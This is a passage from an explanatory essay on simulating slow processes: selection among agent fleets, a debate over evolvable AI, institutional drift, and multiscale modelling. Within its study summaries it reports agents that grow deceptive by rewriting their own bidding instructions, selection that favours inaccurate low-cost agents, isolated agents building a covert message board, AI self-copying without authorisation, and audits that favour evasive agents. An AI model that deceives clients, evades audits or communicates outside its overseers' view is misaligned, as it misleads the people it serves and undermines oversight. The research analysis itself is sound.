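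This is a serious problem for anyone who selects agents by a single number. Selecting by customer ratings could similarly make the retailer's fleet grant refunds too easily, if the designs that please customers also tend to do that. The token charge's effect on arithmetic was predictable, because researchers already knew that models do better when they write out their reasoning. But a correlation between, say, friendliness and carelessness with private data might go unnoticed until the fleet had changed.

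A buyer who checks some of the answers could counteract this. Suppose a market charges for tokens and also fines an agent 500 units for each error the buyer catches. Take a careful design with 443 tokens and 94 per cent accuracy, and a quick one with 160 tokens and 10 per cent, which are the final averages of the two markets. If the buyer checks a share q of the answers, the costs per answer are

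careful: 443 + 500 · 0.06 · q

quick: 160 + 500 · 0.90 · q

At these prices, the careful design is cheaper only if q, the share of answers the buyer checks, is above 0.67, so a buyer who checks half the answers would still select for silent calculators. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up using markets that price both traits. A useful design for such a market would vary the share of answers checked.

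### Keeping staff by token use or by results

Selection can also act on the people who use agents. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated two software firms, each with 12 employees played by language models. Each employee supervised a coding agent in a different style instead of writing code themselves. One firm ranked employees by how many tokens their agent used, the other by how many verified solutions it produced per dollar of computing. After each of five periods, the firm replaced its bottom three employees with copies of its top three, and each copy had a 20 per cent chance of one change in style.

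The first firm produced work worth about $7,800 at a cost of about $21,000. The second produced slightly more, worth about $8,200, at a cost of about $5,600. These figures depend on assumed wages and task values, but the gap in costs is large.

The two firms also gave their staff different instructions, so this gap can't be attributed to selection. The first firm told staff to keep the agent working and to be hard to satisfy, while the second told them to stop once the result was correct. In a separate test on single tasks, where nobody lost a job, token use was about 21,500 with instructions like the first firm's and 9,400 with instructions like the second's. Isolating the effect of selection would require both firms to give the same instructions and differ only in which staff they kept.

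Only about three new styles would also be expected from 15 replacements with a 20 per cent chance of a change at each, so the firms mostly selected among the styles they had started with. Each ranking rule was used in only one firm, and each employee did 20 tasks per period. If employees solve about half their tasks, chance alone typically moves a 20-task score by about 11 percentage points, so a second run could easily end with different styles.

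### Rewriting instructions after a lost bid

Researchers also use "evolution" for a process that involves no selection among agents. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a contract. Each knows its own true abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the agents tell it. Afterwards, an agent reads the session, works out what went wrong and rewrites its own instructions.

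The study covered 50 bidding scenarios and six models. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the models won between 2 and 10 per cent of contracts before the rewrite and between 20 and 48 per cent after it. The share of their turns containing a false claim rose for every model, and for GPT-5 it went from 64 to 78 per cent.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy. In game theory, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative can't spread once almost everyone uses it. The experiment doesn't test that, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and nobody copied or removed any agents. Testing stability would require a population of mostly deceptive bidders with a few honest ones, and many rounds of replacement.

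It is also unclear whether honesty is a disadvantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after its instructions were rewritten to favour truthful strategies. But this result is hard to interpret, because the share of its turns containing false claims fell while the total number of false claims per session rose.

The experiment is more informative about variation. In the arithmetic market, Claude rewrote prompts without knowing which agents had done well, whereas an agent that rewrites its own instructions after losing a sale knows what it wants to fix. If its usual fix is to exaggerate more, deception could spread through a fleet before the firm replaced any agents. As a control, agents could rewrite their instructions after reading a session with the outcome removed. If they became equally deceptive, the cause would be a bias in rewriting, and competition would contribute little.

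### Five hundred users copying one another

Replacing agents for thousands of generations would be expensive if a language model had to make every decision. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having the models write their strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini produced 9,216 strategies for three games, half with a selfish attitude and half with a collective one, which puts the group first. The models then turned the strategies into short programs that could play each other without further calls to a model. Writing them took a day or two, and each analysis took a few hours.

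In the public goods game, each player keeps a unit of money or pays it into a pot, and the game doubles the pot and divides it equally. In the collective risk game, everybody receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that regrows.

The researchers simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In each generation the users played at least four games and then compared themselves with another user chosen at random. Whether user i copied user j depended on the Fermi rule:

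P(i copies j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i)))

π is a user's total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of selection. With β = 1, the value in the main experiment, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, a peer who is 0.1 ahead 52.5 per cent of the time, and one who is ahead by the maximum of 1 about 73 per cent of the time. In addition, each user's model and attitude each had a 0.25 per cent chance per generation of changing at random.

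The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Welfare is 0 for the worst total payoff possible in the game and 100 for the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 (%) | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 (%) | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 | 65 | 11 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18 | 57 | 9 | 23 |
| Common resource | 56 | 91 | 19 | 15 |

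Large groups do badly in the public goods game because a player who pays in one unit gets back half of it in a group of 4 but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64, so selfishness is much more profitable. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative players, who earn more together than selfish players do.

Precomputed strategies have the same weakness as the lookup tables in *GenWorld*. Selection could only act on six combinations of model and attitude, and no user could come up with a new strategy in generation 500. The experiment can show which of these combinations win, but not which new ones a real population would produce.

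The researchers also varied β, the strength of selection, to test whether stronger selection saves time without changing where the population ends up. It did change the outcome in the public goods game with groups of 4, where the share of collective users settled at 53 per cent with β = 0.25, 40 per cent with β = 1 and 18 per cent with β = 4. Random changes and chance copying keep pushing the population towards a mixture, and stronger selection outweighs them. The poor outcome in large groups was much more robust, with welfare no higher than 26 in any game at any of the three strengths.

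Willis and colleagues present their results as showing where selection leads and make no claim about how soon a population would get there. If users reconsidered their choice of assistant once a month, 2,000 generations would take 167 years.

### How long a slight advantage takes

The time a better design needs to spread follows from its advantage per generation. Let x be the design's share of the fleet. Its odds are x/(1 − x), so a share of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99. If the design has a constant advantage s, the logarithm of its odds grows by s in every generation:

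ln[x_t/(1 − x_t)] = ln[x_0/(1 − x_0)] + s·t

The design's log-odds are −4.6 at 1 per cent of the fleet and 0 at 50 per cent, so with s = 0.05 it needs 4.6/0.05, or about 92 generations, to get from 1 per cent to half the fleet. Under the Fermi rule, s is 0.05 when, for example, β = 1 and the payoff gap is 0.1. A user of the worse design who meets a user of the better one then copies it 52.5 per cent of the time, and the reverse happens 47.5 per cent of the time, a difference of 0.05.

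| Advantage s | Generations from 1% to 50% | With weekly generations | With monthly generations | Share after 25 generations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 9 years | 38 years | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 92 | under 2 years | nearly 8 years | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 5 months | 2 years | 60 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 weeks | 5 months | nearly 100 |

After 25 generations, a design with s = 0.05 has grown from 1 to 3.4 per cent of the fleet, and an experimenter would probably conclude that nothing had happened. But if a firm reviewed its whole fleet every week, the design would spread to half its agents within two years.

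In this calculation, a generation has passed when the number of replacements equals the number of agents. The 25 rounds of the arithmetic market contained far fewer than 25 generations. When the market fined errors, the program made about 18 replacements among 20 agents, less than one generation. When the market charged for tokens, the program made about 50 replacements, or two and a half generations. For one agent's descendants to make up half of the population in two and a half generations, their odds had to more than triple in each generation. If the retailer replaces only one agent in twenty at each monthly review, a generation takes 20 months, and 92 generations take about 150 years.

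Chance can also hide a slight advantage in small populations. In a standard model that replaces one agent at a time, a single agent among 20 has a 5 per cent chance of taking over if it has no advantage and a 7.7 per cent chance if s = 0.05. An experimenter would need well over 1,000 runs per condition to detect that difference reliably.

In simple models, the likely outcomes of selection depend on N·s and N·m, where N is the number of agents and m is the chance of a random change per agent and generation. An experimenter can therefore legitimately speed up slow selection by multiplying s and m by five and dividing N by five, which leaves both products unchanged. Then 200 agents with an advantage s of 0.25 should do in about 18 generations what 1,000 agents with an advantage of 0.05 do in 92. Raising β alone, as in the copying experiment, changes one product without the other.

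The method assumes that a stronger advantage favours the same designs as a weaker one, which isn't guaranteed with language models. A small charge for tokens might favour agents that write out their working concisely, whereas a large one favours agents that skip it. Running the market at two or three token prices would show whether the same prompts win at each.

The retailer can estimate s from its own records. If a prompt's share of the fleet goes from 10 to 14 per cent over eight generations, its log-odds have risen by 0.38, so s is about 0.05. This calculation doesn't distinguish selection from copying bias or chance, but it shows whether a 25-round experiment could plausibly reproduce the change.

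### The dispute over evolvable AI

These experiments leave open whether the choices of developers and buyers resemble a rule that automatically removes bankrupt agents. This question is central to a dispute that ran through 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels began it with a paper warning that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people decide which traits count and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises without anyone choosing it.

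The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered with a letter, "Domesticated, not feral". A feral animal descends from domesticated ones but breeds without human control, and Boudry thinks that AI is nowhere near that point. The letter condenses his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Müller and his co-authors consider the system a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry argues that it is breeding, because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents reproduce.

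They also disagree about what happens after release. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that once anyone can copy and modify a model, many users and competitors influence which versions spread. A developer may select for obedience, but platforms may then select for engagement, and attackers for the ability to cause damage. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one dangerous type. An AI bred to be addictive can do harm, but in his view the harm comes from human aims, as it does with cigarettes.

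*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge increasingly complex systems only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests are poor at finding rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. This is a fair answer for common traits but a weak one for rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

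The speed of AI evolution is also disputed. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which publicised the original paper, stressed in a statement that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for random mutations. Boudry believes that a drive for self-preservation would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but they accept that this ability didn't come from evolution.

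Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so they are closer on policy than their exchange might suggest. The reply appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out what people lose when they delay a useful technology.

### How closely laboratory selection resembles the real kind

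If Boudry is right, the arithmetic market leaves out the breeder's judgement. A real buyer would notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten and stop using it, whatever it cost to run. A more realistic experiment would include somebody who inspects the agents and can overrule the market. Pilgrim and colleagues partly agree. They expect bad agents to do worse wherever customers verify the work, but add that in some fields customers can't or don't verify it.

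Their result also shows a limit of Boudry's distinction. The token market was a breeder scenario, because people wrote the payment rule and controlled the copying, yet it produced agents that can't multiply, which nobody wanted. Domestication can therefore produce traits the breeder never chose and wouldn't have accepted. Whether a fleet drifts this way depends less on who controls reproduction than on whether anyone measures the trait that is changing.

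If Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are right, a market with one fixed rule is too orderly to be realistic. An experiment would need several selectors with different criteria, such as a developer who rewards obedience and a platform that rewards engagement, and some copying that none of them controls. It would also need attempts to remove bad agents, because the three researchers expect imperfect control to favour agents that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

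A short run could test that last prediction. Suppose an audit removes 90 per cent of the ordinary bad agents in each generation but only 50 per cent of the evasive ones, which are better at hiding. The ratio of evasive to ordinary bad agents then grows fivefold per generation, so the evasive type can go from 1 per cent of the bad agents to half of them in three generations. A short run could not produce a new drive that takes thousands of generations to evolve, so the absence of such a drive after 25 rounds would not be evidence for Boudry's view.

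Better deployment records would help decide which kind of experiment is closer to reality. In another letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking whether an agent system has a working evolutionary loop. They would look for five properties: agents that can create new instances, prompts or memories that persist in the copies, ways of varying them, pressures that favour some variants, and access to the outside world. They also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model versions. With these records, the retailer could calculate how fast each design is spreading. If it also logged the reason for each replacement, it could count how often a manager overruled the ratings.

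## Representing slow change in institutions

The rules around an agent fleet also change, usually more slowly than the agents. The retailer can replace an agent design in an afternoon, but it may need a year to change who approves large refunds, and the staff may take even longer to get used to the change. Institutional change is the hardest of the four slow processes to speed up, because much of it happens in people and organisations that an experimenter can't copy or restart.

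### Rules on paper and rules in practice

An institution is a set of rules and settled practices that outlasts the people who follow it. Examples include courts, tax systems and a retailer's procedure for approving refunds. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, describes two definitions that the economist Masahiko Aoki tried to reconcile. The first treats an institution as the rules of a game, such as laws, contracts and social norms, and the second as the stable pattern of behaviour that emerges when people play it.

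If the retailer's managers sign large refunds without reading them, the handbook still requires a signature, so nothing has changed under the first definition, but the old institution has gone under the second. A simulation that records only the text of its rules would not capture this change. It should also record what happens to refunds that a manager ought to refuse.

Institutional drift happens when a rule stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effect. It differs from institutional adaptation, which somebody decides on. The political scientist Jacob Hacker used the term this way in 2004 to describe American social programmes, which covered less and less of the risk that families faced although their rules had hardly changed. Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney distinguished drift from three other kinds of gradual change.

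| Kind of change | What happens to the rules | AI example | What a simulation has to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | A journal abolishes human peer review and lets AI reviewers decide | Repeal of a rule |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones | A hospital keeps its doctors' sign-off and adds an AI check before it | Rules that pile up and interact |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while circumstances move | The retailer still requires signatures, but large refunds rise from 20 a day to 400 | Surroundings that change under a fixed rule |
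| Conversion | Old rules serve a new purpose | The retailer stores chats to settle disputes, then trains agents on them | People or agents who can reinterpret a rule |

In the drift example, a manager with an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each of 20 refunds, but 72 seconds for each of 400. Displacement and layering usually leave a dated decision that a researcher can look up, but drift and conversion may not, so a designer can easily overlook them.

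In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental change could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any single failure. These systems serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If a government raised most of its taxes from companies run by AI, it would have less reason to listen to voters, even if elections continued.

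### Why institutions resist acceleration

Several processes set the pace of institutional change, and most of them are slow. Many budgets are set once a year, and laws need drafting, consultation and votes. If a fifth of the retailer's staff leave each year, half of those who remember the old refund procedure will be gone in about three years. Nobody knows what determines how fast habits change.

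Between annual budget rounds, auditors report, newspapers publish complaints, and departments lobby for money. These events affect the next budget, so an experimenter who held twelve rounds in one day would remove much of this influence and simulate a different process. The process would also be different if rules changed monthly while staff still took three years to turn over, because the two rates would no longer be in their normal ratio.

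Institutions are also hard to copy. Researchers can retrain ten copies of a model under one condition and ten under another, but most institutions exist only once, and researchers can't rerun them without the change they want to study.

### The cap on arXiv submissions

A recent example is arXiv, the server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv said that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. *Times Higher Education* reported in November that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time.

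Two of the four kinds of change appear here. As submissions doubled, the existing moderation rules applied to many more papers than anyone had designed them for, which is drift. The cap then added a new rule to the existing ones, which is layering.

The October figure doesn't prove that the cap failed. If submissions double in two years, they grow by an average of about 2.9 per cent a month, and at that rate there would have been about 41,500 in October. The actual number was slightly higher, but it might have been higher still without the cap. There are also reasons to expect only a small effect. The cap doesn't affect growth from new submitters with one paper each, and if it counts only the person who submits, five co-authors who take turns could still post ten papers a month.

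An experimenter could simulate two years of growing submissions in a few hours, but arXiv's decision would be much harder to simulate. A program that imposes a cap once submissions have doubled would get the date right only because the designer had built that date into it. In a useful simulation, the delay would have to result from the moderators' workload, the complaints they received and the need to get several people to agree.

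### Agents that make their own rules

One way around this problem is to leave human institutions aside and study which rules AI agents develop among themselves. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate tasks but only one shared machine to run their code on. Each agent had 25 minutes to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation, and did up to four such tasks in a row.

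To use the machine, an agent requested a slot and bid some of its 1,000 credits. It could then send private messages to its rivals before all the agents voted on the order. They were prompted to treat the bids as the main criterion. After each task, an agent wrote a report on its progress and negotiations, which it could use in the next task.

The researchers looked for emergent institutions, which they define as rules or commitments that agents devise themselves and that still influence who gets the machine in later rounds. In one case, an agent proposed settling ties by task number, and another later applied this rule, calling it "the board's established tie-break". Agents also offered favours in return for later ones. Claude Opus 5 did this in 19 per cent of rounds, and the four older or cheaper models in at most 4 per cent.

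With the Chinese model GLM-5.3, agents exchanged favours in 18 per cent of rounds and formed coalitions in 27 per cent. Both rates fell to zero when the agents couldn't remember earlier rounds.

The deals often broke down late in a run, when agents began to outbid one another. In runs with unequal deadlines, the average bid of GLM-5.3 agents that still had plenty of time rose from 46 credits in the first task to 236 in the fourth. This breakdown could be an institution decaying, but the experiment's design may have caused it. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, the reports encouraged agents to drop any strategy that hadn't completed the task. The best model on the public leaderboard fully solves only 4.5 per cent of the tasks, so agents had reason to drop almost any strategy, including their agreements.

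Agents may also invent rules outside such experiments. The researchers cite an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. They invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO to manage the files they shared. The incident makes the laboratory result more believable but doesn't show how long such conventions last.

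No agents joined or left during the *SCARCE* runs, so the experiment couldn't test whether a rule outlives the agents that made it. *TerraLingua* (2026), which had turnover, placed 20 agents on a grid where they had to find food, could reproduce, and died after at most 100 steps. Each condition had five runs of up to 3,000 steps, or 30 times the maximum lifespan. Agents could write notes that stayed on the grid after their deaths, and later agents could read, change or destroy them.

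The notes grew into plans for sharing energy, guides to finding food and, more rarely, claims to authority. Around step 2,600 of one run, a note ordered all agents to report to a certain square. Over the next hundred steps, other notes called for independence, and at step 2,790 a new one threatened agents that cooperated without authorisation. A run of 1,000 steps would have ended before this dispute began. However, an order written on the grid doesn't show that any agent obeyed it.

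The most useful control was a condition in which agents could write notes but not see them afterwards. These groups had the least shared memory and division of labour of any condition, and their agents rarely built on earlier ideas. An AI observer still identified more cultural norms per group than in any other condition, so agents could apparently spread norms by talking. The researchers suspect that these norms didn't last, but they infer this from the agents' lack of visible notes. It would be better to measure how many steps each norm survived.

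The control also removed text from the agents' prompts, which may have made their decisions easier. When agents instead received 20 steps of history, their populations lasted 755 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the main condition. Giving agents more memory to speed up cultural growth could therefore end the run early.

Both experiments compress rounds of bargaining, and *TerraLingua* also compresses generations. Neither has an acceleration factor, because nobody knows how many months of deployment a round or a lifetime represents. The designers chose in advance what is scarce and how agents can bargain or leave records. *Emergence World* also gives agents a ready-made voting procedure, which makes rule changes easier to count but means that even more of the institution is supplied by the designers.

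Errors are most likely to appear as differences between what agents write and what they do. In *SCARCE*, three language models labelled the agents' behaviour, and they may have counted a promise as an institution even if it had no effect. The labels can be checked against the machine's schedule, which shows whether an agent that promised the first slot to another gave it up.

Neither experiment was set up to study institutional drift, which requires circumstances to change after a rule has formed. To study it, an experimenter could wait until the agents have settled on a rule for sharing food, then cut the food supply by 1 per cent every ten steps, which would halve it after about 700 steps. If the agents still cited the rule but no longer shared, the experiment would have produced drift.

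### Language models in place of people

Most institutions that matter to the retailer consist of people. A language model can play these people, and the months between their decisions then take no time to simulate. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang and colleagues keep a fixed population of simulated people or organisations and update their surroundings after each step. The program can replay the beginning of a run exactly and then split it into two branches, one with a new policy and one without. Within the model, any difference between the branches comes from the policy. The researchers point out that claims about the policy's effect in the real world need outside evidence.

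One study simulates China's national programme for buying drugs, the closest of its cases to an institution. The simulated government sets the rules, firms bid, and hospitals report how much they need. These actors are reinforcement learning programs rather than language models, trained by strengthening choices that earn a reward. The researchers compared the simulated winners in 325 drug markets with the historical ones, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly chosen winners. The model scored 0.790, compared with 0.784 for an earlier model in which only the firms made decisions.

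The two models fit the record of winners almost equally well, but median social welfare was 27 per cent higher when the government and hospitals also made decisions. This record can't show which model represents the government better. The simulated government was trained to maximise welfare, so its choices may be very different from those of officials who mostly repeat last year's procedure.

Another case allows a stricter test because each step is one real month. A panel of 300 simulated manufacturing firms answers survey questions about orders, production and jobs. Their answers produce an estimate of the US purchasing managers' index, in which a value above 50 means that manufacturing is expanding. The test covered 32 months after the language model's knowledge cutoff, so the results weren't in its training data.

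The average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 from assuming each month that the index wouldn't change. The panel predicted the direction of change correctly 17 times out of 29 (58.6 per cent), compared with 15 (51.7 per cent) for market forecasts. Random guessing would get at least 17 right about 23 per cent of the time. The panel also received new economic data and news every month. A simulation of an institution two years into the future would have no such data to correct it, so its errors could build up.

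The fixed population is another limitation. If nobody retires and nobody new arrives, a simulated organisation can't forget why it introduced a rule.

A more general objection is that simulated people are too similar. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that language models tend to act as an "average persona" because training favours common responses over rare ones. They reviewed 21 simulation studies, of which 14 compared the agents with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked how much individuals differed, and most of these found less variety among the agents than among people.

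Giving simulated agents too little variety can reverse a conclusion about an institution. For example, 100 managers may be required to read every refund before signing it, but each stops reading once a certain number of colleagues have stopped. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this mechanism in 1978. If one manager needs no colleagues to have stopped, another needs one, another two, and so on up to 99, the first manager stops, which is enough for the second, and eventually all 100 stop. If a language model gives every manager the average threshold of about 50, nobody stops, and it appears that the managers will always follow the rule.

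Even when agents show little variety, Wu and colleagues accept broad patterns across a group if the agents' average behaviour matches that of people. They are more doubtful about exact percentages and warn against reading much into a single agent's decisions. If the average is also wrong, the simulation may be useless for understanding people.

Variety can also shrink during a run, even if each agent starts with a different persona. Taillandier and colleagues propose to measure this with

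DHI(t) = 1 − Var(X_t)/Var(X_0)

where X is some attitude or choice and Var is its variance across the agents. Suppose simulated managers disagree about the right refund limit, with a standard deviation of 40 dollars at the start and 20 dollars after a year. The variance has fallen to a quarter of its original value, so the index is 0.75. Real colleagues also come to agree with one another, so a high value is only suspicious if people in a similar organisation converge less.

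Every run of a simulation may converge on the model's default opinion, so repeating it won't necessarily show whether the agents' conversations affected the result. Taillandier and colleagues suggest replacing the agents with simple ones that never interact but make each choice as often as the original agents did. If the overall result stays the same, the conversations probably contributed nothing to it.

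In this approach, the designer invents the personas, the actions available to them and how the organisation responds. If officials can only "approve" or "refuse", for example, the simulation cannot show them approving something without reading it.

### People who play officials for an afternoon

Real people can supply some of the missing variety. In a scenario exercise, they play ministers, regulators or company heads, while a facilitator describes events and announces the results of their decisions. Half an hour of discussion may represent six months.

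Some evidence suggests that acting out a conflict helps predict how it will end. Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, described six conflicts to game theorists, people who relied on their own judgement, and groups who played the parties involved. The role-players reached the real outcome in 64 per cent of cases, while the game theorists predicted it in 37 per cent and those using their own judgement in 28 per cent.

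Six conflicts are a small sample, but the difference is large. The result applies best to situations like those Green studied, in which a few parties negotiate and reach a decision. Institutional drift has no single negotiation or decision for the players to act out.

Exercises can also reveal weaknesses without predicting anything. In 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. Officials were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and states had trouble obtaining supplies. Similar problems appeared when Covid-19 arrived the following year. The confusion among the players was a finding because nobody had written it into the scenario. The pandemic and its 586,000 American deaths were not predictions, since the designers had chosen them.

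The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for the US government, explained such discoveries by pointing out that even imaginative analysts can't list the things that would never occur to them. An opposing player may do one of those things.

Exercises about AI have produced recurring patterns too. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about the development of advanced AI. Races between developers destabilised the simulated world, and international agreements were often fragile. These patterns are worth investigating, but the sessions shared a design and a set of assumptions about AI, and most groups will race if a game's rules reward speed.

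An exercise covers a long period in a short time, but people still think at their normal speed. They have no time to forget a promise, change jobs or grow bored. This seriously limits the study of drift, because people often become careless after long periods without problems. A manager may stop checking refunds after 500 harmless ones. In an exercise, players pay attention because they know something is about to happen.

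The organisers could instead start with an institution that has already drifted. They might give the players 400 refunds to sign in an hour, a few of them fraudulent, without mentioning that the sign-off rule was written when there were only 20 refunds a day. This would show whether the players noticed the drift and how they responded, but not how long it had taken.

One reason to replace the players with language models is that the models can repeat an exercise hundreds of times. Taillandier and colleagues consider games of this kind one of the best uses of language-model agents, because believable conversation matters more in them than accurate forecasts. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with more than a hundred national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts often agreed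 on broad strategy but differed on specific actions. The models' decisions also hardly changed when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so hundreds of simulated games could contain less variety than a few with real people.

### Simulating the arXiv cap

The table applies the three approaches to the arXiv cap.

| Approach | What runs faster | What the designer has to invent | How an error would show |
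|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents submit papers under the cap | Months of submissions | The agents' reasons for publishing, and the moderators' capacity | Agents evade the cap in a way that arXiv's records don't contain |
| Language models play authors and moderators | The time between decisions | How much each author wants to publish, and what arXiv can do about it | The simulated number of submissions misses the real one in October and later months |
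| Moderators and researchers play themselves | Months of consultation | The growth in submissions, and the events that make it urgent | Another group with the same scenario chooses a very different rule |

AI agents would be most useful for finding loopholes. If the agents had co-authors take turns submitting, for example, arXiv could check whether regular submitters passed more papers to their co-authors after 1 October. Language models playing people might estimate how submissions respond to a stricter cap, if they had first reproduced several months of real figures. Moderators in an exercise could identify practical problems, such as who decides on exceptions.

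These simulations probably wouldn't explain why arXiv acted in October 2026 and not a year earlier. For that, a researcher would need meeting minutes, figures on the moderators' workload and interviews with the people who made the decision. A designer could then set the delay in a simulation from this evidence instead of guessing it.

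## Combining fast and slow processes in one model

arXiv changes its rules every few months or years, while its users post more than a thousand papers a day. The retailer has a similar mixture. Its agents finish a chat in minutes, but their habits take weeks to spread and the rules around them can take years to change. Simulating every chat until the slowest process has run its course is usually too expensive. Mathematicians and engineers have an old way around this, which is to simulate the fast part only long enough to find out where the slow part is heading. It has saved a lot of computing with simple agents, but agents that remember things in text are a much harder case.

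### Following only the slow part

Let x stand for whatever changes quickly, such as the length of the customer queue, and y for something that changes slowly, such as the share of agents with a certain habit. A slow-fast model has the form

dx/dt = f(x, y)

dy/dt = ε · g(x, y)

The functions f and g describe how x and y change, and ε is a small number, so y hardly moves in the time x needs to settle. This condition is timescale separation. When it holds, a modeller can keep y fixed, let x settle into its usual pattern, and average g over that pattern. The average, G, depends only on y:

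G(y) = average of g(x, y) over the settled pattern of x

dy/dt ≈ ε · G(y)

The fast part has now disappeared from the equation, and only y has to be followed.

Suppose some of the retailer's agents use a shortcut and approve refunds without looking up the order. Other agents copy them, but only when the queue is long. During a long queue, the share y of agents with the shortcut grows at a rate of 0.1·y(1 − y) per day, because spreading needs both an agent to copy and an agent that hasn't copied yet. During a short queue it doesn't grow. If the queue rises and falls several times a day and is long 30 per cent of the time, the share grows over the weeks at

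dy/dt = 0.3 · 0.1·y(1 − y) = 0.03·y(1 − y)

The model should average the rate of change, not the queue length. If the average queue is 8 customers and agents copy the shortcut only when more than 15 are waiting, a model that uses the average queue will predict that the shortcut never spreads, even if the queue sometimes exceeds 15.

Tsoumanis, Rajendran and colleagues (2012), in *Coarse-graining the dynamics of network evolution*, give a small example in which the fast variable settles at a single value:

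dx/dt = 50(√y − x)

dy/dt = 2 − y − x

Here x quickly approaches √y, so a modeller can replace x with √y and use dy/dt = 2 − y − √y, in which y settles at 1. If x starts at 2 and y at 0, after 0.05 units of time x has fallen to about 0.3, while y has risen only to about 0.06.

In the same example, the average of x and y drops from 1 to about 0.2 in that short time, although the slow process has barely begun. A coarse variable, meaning a summary number for a whole population, can therefore describe the long run well but still change abruptly at the start of a simulation.

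### Simulating two days and skipping thirteen

Nobody can write down f and g for a population of language-model agents. Kevrekidis, Gear and colleagues, in *Equation-Free Multiscale Computation*, showed how to manage without them. Their approach assumes that an equation for the coarse variables exists, but it estimates the rate of change from short simulations whenever it needs one. The version that jumps ahead in time is called coarse projective integration:

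1. Choose a few coarse variables, such as the share of agents that use the shortcut.
2. Build a complete population with the chosen values. The mathematicians call this lifting.
3. Simulate the population in full detail for a short time, and ignore the first part, in which the fast variables settle. This part is the healing time.
4. Measure the coarse variables at two moments and calculate their rate of change.
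5. Multiply the rate by the length of the jump and add the result to the current values.
6. Build a new population with the new values and return to step 3.

If the retailer simulates 2 days and then skips 13, each cycle covers 15 days. A 180-day period then takes 12 cycles and 24 simulated days, which reduces the number of days to simulate by a factor of 7.5.

This calculation leaves out random noise. Erban, Kevrekidis and Othmer, in *An equation-free computational approach for extracting population-level behavior from individual-based models*, divide the gain by the number of copies, k, that each burst of simulation needs:

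gain = (T + Δt)/(k·Δt)

Δt is the time simulated and T is the time skipped. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents use the shortcut and the designer measures how much it spreads in one day. On average, about 1.4 more agents will adopt it, with a typical random error of 1.2, and the jump multiplies that error by 13. Measuring the rate to within 10 per cent requires running about 70 copies. The gain is then about 0.1, which means the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as one ordinary run.

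Erban and colleagues note that this comparison may be too harsh, because the jumps follow the average course of many runs. A designer who wanted the average of 70 full runs would still cut the computation by a factor of 7.5.

### A shortcut that spreads too late

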